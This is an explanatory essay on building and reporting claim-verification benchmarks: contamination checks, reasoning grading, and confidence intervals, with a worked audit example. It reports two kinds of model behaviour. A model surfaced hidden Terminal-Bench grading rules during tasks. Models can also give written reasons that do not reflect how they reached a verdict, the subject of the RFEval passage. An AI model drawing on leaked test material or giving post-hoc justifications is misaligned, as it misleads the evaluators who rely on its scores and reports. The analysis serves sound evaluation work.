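For most of the models, the verdict column is an average of three runs, while the graders looked only at the most accurate run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average and spread imply that its best run had 70 correct verdicts. Only 43 of these had correct reasons. People's scores fell by just 3 points when their reasons also had to be correct.

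A reasoning accuracy of 43% is above chance, even though it is below 50%. Someone tossing a coin would get half the verdicts right but would have no valid reasons for them, so the baseline for reasoning accuracy is close to zero.

Always answering "contradictory" would get between about 54% and 62% of the verdicts right, because the F1 scores and accuracies together imply that this share of the 100 backstories is contradictory. Gemini's 68.7% is only 7 to 15 points better. Its k of about 0.3 suggests that many of its correct verdicts were guesses. This calculation needs no human graders, but it can't show which verdicts were guesses or what went wrong in the reasoning.

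These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The results are better evidence that a model can reach the right verdict by wrong reasoning than of what current models can do.

### Why a new claim doesn't prevent recall

A model can remember the facts that settle a claim even if it has never seen the claim itself. If it remembers what Faria does in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, it can judge a new statement about his past without opening the book. Newly written backstories therefore rule out contamination by the test items, but they don't prevent models from relying on memorisation, contrary to what Yu and colleagues argue.

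Some models remember some books in great detail. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 74% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, but less than 6% of *1984*. But a model can judge a backstory just by knowing the plot, which it could have learned from summaries and reviews.

The backstories seem to make recall less useful. In samples of about 100 items, GPT-4o answered 80.2% of NoCha's public claims correctly without the books, but only 56% of the PRELUDE items. NoCha's claims describe events in the plot, while a backstory requires a model to work out what would follow from an event the book never mentions. Gemini's higher score without the book could come from remembering more of the plots, or from a better sense of what suits a story. For instance, it might reject a backstory in which a general in a realistic historical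 novel learns magic, without remembering anything the general does in the book.

Gemini's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 63.3% when it received passages from the book. The passages came to about 20,000 tokens, while the books average 408,000, so a model typically saw around 5% of the text. The drop therefore doesn't show that reading the book is unhelpful. With so little context, models sometimes rejected a backstory because of something they had not seen. In one case, a model denied that a character's mother had urged him to restore the family's dynasty, because it had failed to recognise a childhood flashback in which she trains him to do so.

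The prompt also told models to use both the passages and their own knowledge of the book, so this run can't separate reading from recall. Yu and colleagues report no run in which a model received a whole novel, so readers can't calculate how much the complete evidence would have helped. A benchmark builder who wants this kind of task to test reading should write the backstories for unpublished or very recent novels and supply the full text.

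### Deciding whether a reason is right

Grading reasons is harder than grading verdicts because there may be more than one good reason. In one PRELUDE item, Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, rescues an officer, Wu Anguo, and receives a famous book on military strategy as thanks. A model correctly answered that this contradicts the novel, but its reason was that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass, so he could not have served in Beihai. In fact, he was fighting at Hulao Pass on behalf of Beihai. Yu and colleagues accept a different reason, that the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. The model's reason is clearly wrong, but a careful reader could dispute the official one too.

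In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) measured how much the choice of standard matters. They gave three models 84 false health claims, each with the full text of the scientific study it misrepresents. They broke each explanation that accompanied a correct verdict into separate arguments and compared these with expert reviewers' arguments. Two arguments matched if they were about the same type of fallacy and had similar meanings.

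GPT-5 labelled 74.6% of the claims "incorrect", but gave an argument that matched the expert's for only 32.1% of them. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 44.6% and 8.3%. The researchers then checked whether the other arguments were supported by the study, relevant, and sufficient to justify the verdict. Of GPT-5's 158 arguments, 19.0% matched an expert's, but 81.6% either matched or met these three criteria. A benchmark that accepts only the reference explanation would therefore have rejected most of GPT-5's good arguments.

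Allowing for alternatives takes much more work. Ghafoor and colleagues had GPT-5 write five questions about each part of an argument and answer them from both the argument and the study. One researcher then compared the answers by hand and rechecked every part that seemed to lack support. To judge relevance and sufficiency, they used the same three language models that they were testing. A model may rate its own arguments too highly, so a builder should use judges from outside the group being compared.

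Even independent automatic judges can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues used one to score how thoroughly models had checked every part of a claim, and compared its scores with a person's on 50 explanations. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was low partly because most explanations had similar scores, which makes their order harder to agree on. That level of agreement may be enough to compare large groups of explanations, but not to decide whether a particular model deserves credit for a particular item.

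Human grading also limits the number of items. PRELUDE's reasoning accuracies are based on 100 backstories, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points. The models' scores run from 43% to 51%, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and people is too large to be explained that way.

Wrong reasoning is easier to catch when the builder knows exactly what is wrong with a false claim. In a minimal pair, or in a claim with one hidden error, a grader only has to check whether the explanation names that error. Liu and colleagues used a similar test when GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to difficult science questions. The model correctly rejected 75 wrong answers, but a stronger model found that it had identified the actual mistake in only 19. True claims have no error to name, so the model would have to cite evidence for each part of the claim.

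A program can apply some of these checks. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a "supported" verdict only if the model has cited at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and has reported that the evidence covers every part of the claim. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to "not enough information". The second rule targets the same fault as the claims with hidden errors, but it relies on the model's own report, so a model that wrongly reports full coverage will pass it. A stronger test would compare the cited passages with ones that annotators have marked for each part of the claim.

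### When the written reasons aren't the real ones

Even if an explanation is graded perfectly, the grade may not show how the model reached its verdict. A model might reject a claim from memory, then find a passage that justifies the decision, and its explanation would earn full credit. A model could also read the evidence correctly but lose credit for describing its reasoning badly.

*RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning by planting errors in that reasoning. For questions about a set of passages, another language model writes a short, confident argument that contains one serious mistake and leads to the wrong answer. If the tested model continues from this argument without correcting it but still gives its original answer, the answer evidently didn't come from the written reasoning. Keeping the answer is reasonable if the model points out the mistake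 first.

Rewritten evidence can serve the same purpose if builders reverse the sentence the model gave as its reason and make sure nothing else in the evidence settles the claim. A model that keeps its verdict was probably relying on something other than that sentence, however good its first explanation was.

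## Keeping the benchmark valid and reporting its scores

A safeguard that works against current models can fail against later ones. A novel from 2024 is new to a model whose training ended in 2023, but a model trained until 2025 may have seen it. An invented world stays unknown only until someone posts it online. Tests for faulty reasoning also weaken once developers train on similar items. CLIPPER's small models, for example, improved far more on pairs like those they had trained on than on NoCha. Maintainers therefore have to keep checking a benchmark after its release.

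### What NoCha withholds

Karpinska and colleagues have made public only the 63 pairs of NoCha claims about four classic novels. They keep the rest private, partly because the books are under copyright and partly so that companies can't train models on the claims. Companies can still train models on the novels themselves and on the reviews and summaries that readers post, so the researchers also promised to add new books.

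The project page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, lists 164 pairs from 13 books added in November 2024. At the original rates of $3 to $5 a pair, writing them would have cost about $500 to $800. Testing costs more. The original runs of six commercial models came to about $8,000. Scores on only 164 pairs are also rough, with a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The training data of models trained into 2025 may also include text about these books.

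The team ran the new pairs only on models that had beaten random guessing on the old ones, and only on the latest version from each model family. The scores on the leaderboard therefore don't all cover the same pairs. Separate columns for the two batches would make the scores easier to compare. Running a few models that are older than both batches would also help, because a drop in their scores on the new pairs would suggest that those pairs are harder.

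### A public sample solved from memory

In 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that language models had "largely conquered" NoCha's public sample. The evidence, in the appendix to their PRELUDE paper, is that GPT-4o scored 80.2% without the books. It scored only 68.3% when given up to 10,000 tokens of passages retrieved from them.

GPT-4o's 80.2% is its accuracy on single claims, while NoCha's leaderboard reports accuracy on pairs, where both claims must be judged correctly. Most of the percentages in the appendix are consistent with a sample of all 126 public claims. If that was the sample, GPT-4o got 101 claims right and 25 wrong, so it got both claims right in 38 to 50 of the 63 pairs (60% to 79%).

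The score shows that GPT-4o knew *Little Women* and the other classics well enough to judge many claims about them. It doesn't show that the model can check claims against a novel it has to read, and it is little evidence of how the model would do on the private claims. In NoCha's own tests, GPT-4o judged 76.7% of single claims correctly when given the books, slightly less than it scored from memory on the classics.

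Yu and colleagues argue that NoCha becomes less effective as training data grow, because newer models become familiar with its books. That is plausible, but the public sample can't show it, because the classics were in the training data from the start and a single model's score can't show a change over time. A better test would give the private claims, without the books, to models with successively later knowledge cutoffs. This would take little compute, since all 2,002 original claims come to about 46,000 tokens, roughly a third of one average novel in the set.

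The public sample is still useful for trying out prompts, seeing what the claims are like, and comparing scores. If a new model's claim-only score on the private claims approaches its score on the public classics, the private novels are probably no longer new to it.

### Finding test items in the training data

Maintainers with access to a base model, meaning one trained to continue text but not yet turned into an assistant, can look for contamination by the test items themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for four base models and 20 benchmarks, though none of the benchmarks was for claim verification.

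Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer. The copy could differ in capitalization and spacing, but a paraphrase didn't count. The researchers excluded anything already in the prompt.

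Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Its output included a spelling mistake, "examble", from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

They then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | Original average (%) | Leaked items counted as wrong (%) | Loss (points) |
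|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and Hy3-preview moved from third to first.

Giving no credit for leaked items amounts to assuming that the model would have failed all of them, which is too harsh. This rule lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%, but the published figures imply that it solved all six problems it had not reproduced. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions that had not leaked. It might have answered most of the leaked items correctly even if it had never seen them.

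The leak seems to matter more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%), but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The check found no GPQA leaks for the other three models, which scored 48% to 51% on the whole set. ERNIE's lead of at least 8 points therefore disappears on the questions it had not reproduced. The leaked questions could also be easier. Maintainers should report both the score with no credit for leaked items and the score on the remaining items.

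Minimal pairs can cause false positives in such a check. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of twin sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one twin in the prompt can write the other without having trained on it. The check counted 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as reproduced for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence of a leak, but they still deduct these items in their adjusted averages, which accounts for over a third of the small drops in the averages of DeepSeek and Hy3-preview. In a claim verification benchmark, the check should ignore matches to the partner of any claim in the prompt.

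A model can fail to reproduce an item it was trained on, so finding no match doesn't prove that the item was absent from the training data. The method also can't detect when a model judges a claim using facts it already knows.

Hiding material during the test isn't enough if it is available elsewhere. Qin and colleagues also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks hosted online. The model doesn't see the grading tests while it works. When asked to list its instructions for a task to harmonise a tune, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in those tests. According to an automatic judge, it stated such hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

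### Leaking items on purpose

Maintainers can estimate how much a leak would inflate their benchmark's scores by deliberately training a model on leaked material. In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on material from their own fake news benchmark, ranging from articles on similar topics to the test items with their labels.

The benchmark has three parts. The first uses news stories that people made up or modelled on real ones, and the second uses claims generated from current posts on X, with web pages as evidence. The third replaces the names in an older dataset with invented ones and measures how much accuracy changes. The combined score is:

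combined score = (1 + change in accuracy with invented names) × average of the first two scores

After training on all the leaked items and labels, the model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on the first part and from 0.62 to 0.85 on the second. The change in accuracy with invented names went from +0.03 to −0.18. The combined score therefore rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. With smaller leaks and other kinds of material, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.57.

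The combined score held steady only because the penalty from its third part happened to roughly offset the bad inflation in the other two. Xu and Yan conclude that the score resists contamination, but a different leak could inflate the first two parts without affecting the third. Readers who saw only the combined score would also miss the clearest warning, the 23-point rise on the second part. The paper's claim that contamination inflates performance by "up to 23%" matches the result of this deliberate leak, so readers shouldn't treat it as an estimate for models already in use.

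The experiment is worth repeating for claim verification. A builder could fine-tune a cheap model on half of the items, then compare its scores on the two halves with and without evidence. The differences would show how much a leak could raise scores and whether the claim-only run would reveal it.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping items private makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. New readers confirmed almost all the NoCha labels they checked, but those covered only six books, and outsiders have to trust the maintainers about the rest. The claims about classic novels give some idea of how carefully the annotators worked, but checking them can't uncover a mistake in a claim about a recent novel.

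Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every claim to the company that runs it. The maintainers depend on that company not to train on the claims.

A reasonable compromise is for the maintainers to keep each batch private while it is in use and publish it, with labels and explanations, when they retire it. Until then, a few independent readers can check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The maintainers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code that would change if anyone edited it. When they release the batch, outsiders can use the hash to confirm that the published scores came from that batch.

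Maintainers should retire whole batches, not just the claims that a new model can answer from memory, because removing individual claims changes what the benchmark measures.

### The bias from removing what models know

Suppose a builder has 1,000 claims, half true and half false, and deletes every claim that a current model labels correctly without evidence. The model labels 400 correctly from memory and answers "refuted" for the other 600. Half of those 600 are false, so it gets another 300 right, and the builder deletes 700 claims in total. The remaining 300 are all true, so a system that always answers "supported" scores 100%.

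If the model guesses at random when it can't recall the answer, the remaining 300 claims will be roughly balanced, but it will have guessed wrong on all of them. Its claim-only score on them is therefore zero, which makes the benchmark look fully protected against memory and exaggerates that model's evidence gain. The filter removed only the claims this model got right, so other models can still score above zero without evidence. A model that has memorized the same facts but guesses differently would score about 50%, and a newer model that can answer half of the 300 from memory and guesses on the rest would score about 75%.

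Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims have the wrong label. If the model answers 8 of these correctly from memory, its answers won't match the labels, so all 8 survive, along with about half of the other 12. That leaves 14 wrong labels among about 308 claims, raising the error rate from 2% to 4.5%. These errors may account for some of a filtered benchmark's apparent difficulty. A human score measured before filtering also no longer applies.

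It is usually better to keep all the claims, mark the ones that models seem to know, and report scores for the marked and unmarked claims separately. If a builder has to filter, rejecting claims that older published sources can settle is less biased than rejecting those a particular model gets right. If the builder uses models to filter, they should remove whole pairs, recount the labels, and test the filtered benchmark on models that weren't used for filtering.

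### An audit of 500 pairs

In a hypothetical audit, a benchmark has 500 minimal pairs, each with a short passage that settles both claims. Before testing any model, the maintainer asks independent readers to check 100 randomly chosen pairs, and they dispute the labels of 3.

Half of the 1,000 claims are supported and half are refuted, so the majority baseline is 50%. The guessing baseline for pairs is 25%.

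The model then judges every claim twice, first without the passage and then with it:

| Number of pairs | Both right | Only true claim right | Only false claim right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 170 | 130 | 150 | 50 |
| With evidence | 370 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

Without evidence, the model gets 2 × 170 + 130 + 150 = 620 claims right, or 62%. Correcting for guessing gives k = 0.24, equivalent to knowing about 240 of the claims. A small classifier trained on the claims and labels of other pairs scores only 52%, so most of the model's 62% probably comes from knowledge rather than the wording.

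With evidence, the model gets 850 claims right, or 85%, for an evidence gain of 23 points. It gets 290 claims right only with the evidence and 60 only without it. On the claims it didn't already know, its estimated accuracy is (0.85 − 0.24) / 0.76, or 80%. Its pair accuracy is 370 out of 500, or 74%.

Graders then read the model's explanations for a random sample of 100 of the 370 correct pairs and find correct reasons for both verdicts in 80 pairs. The estimated reasoning accuracy, counted by pair, is 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.59.

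The last step is to calculate the margins of error. For pair accuracy, the usual formula for a percentage gives 3.8 points.

The evidence gain compares two runs on the same claims, so its margin depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(290 + 60 − 230² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.034

The margin for reasoning accuracy is larger, at 6.6 points, because it also includes the uncertainty from grading only 100 pairs. For the disputed labels, the maintainer uses the Wilson interval because the usual formula works badly with a count as small as 3.

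A reader should expect a report like this:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed labels | 3 of 100 pairs | 1–8% | A perfect model might lose a few points |
| Majority baseline | 50% | – | A score near 50% shows no ability |
| Claim alone | 62% | 59–65% | The model can judge some claims without reading |
| Small classifier, claim alone | 52% | 49–55% | There is no clear sign of give-away wording |
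| With evidence | 85% | 83–87% | The model usually gives the right verdict, for whatever reason |
| Evidence gain | 23 points | 20–26 | The evidence helps, though the model may not use it every time |
| Pair accuracy | 74% | 70–78% | The model tells the true claim from the false one in about three pairs out of four |
| Reasoning accuracy | 59% | 53–66% | In roughly 15% of pairs, the verdicts are right but the stated reasons are not |

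Claims in the same pair or about the same document are not independent, so the simple confidence interval formulas for single claims, which assume independence, do not fit them. If many pairs share a document, the maintainer should instead draw whole documents at random with replacement, recalculate each score, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each score is its 95% confidence interval.

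Evaluators should also report which differences between models are too small to be meaningful. Suppose a second model gets 71% of the pairs right. The first model is right on 55 pairs that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 40 that the first gets wrong. The difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.8 points, so this result can't establish which model is better.

A year later, the maintainer tests a newer model on the same pairs. It scores 90% with evidence, 5 points more than the first model, but its claim-only score is 78%, up from 62%. Its k is 0.56, so its estimated accuracy on the claims it didn't know is (0.90 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 77%, compared with 80% for the first model. That drop is within the margin of error, and nothing suggests that the newer model is better at checking claims against evidence. If the maintainer had decided in advance to retire a batch once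 k passed 0.5 for any leading model, these 500 pairs would now be due for release and replacement by a newer batch.
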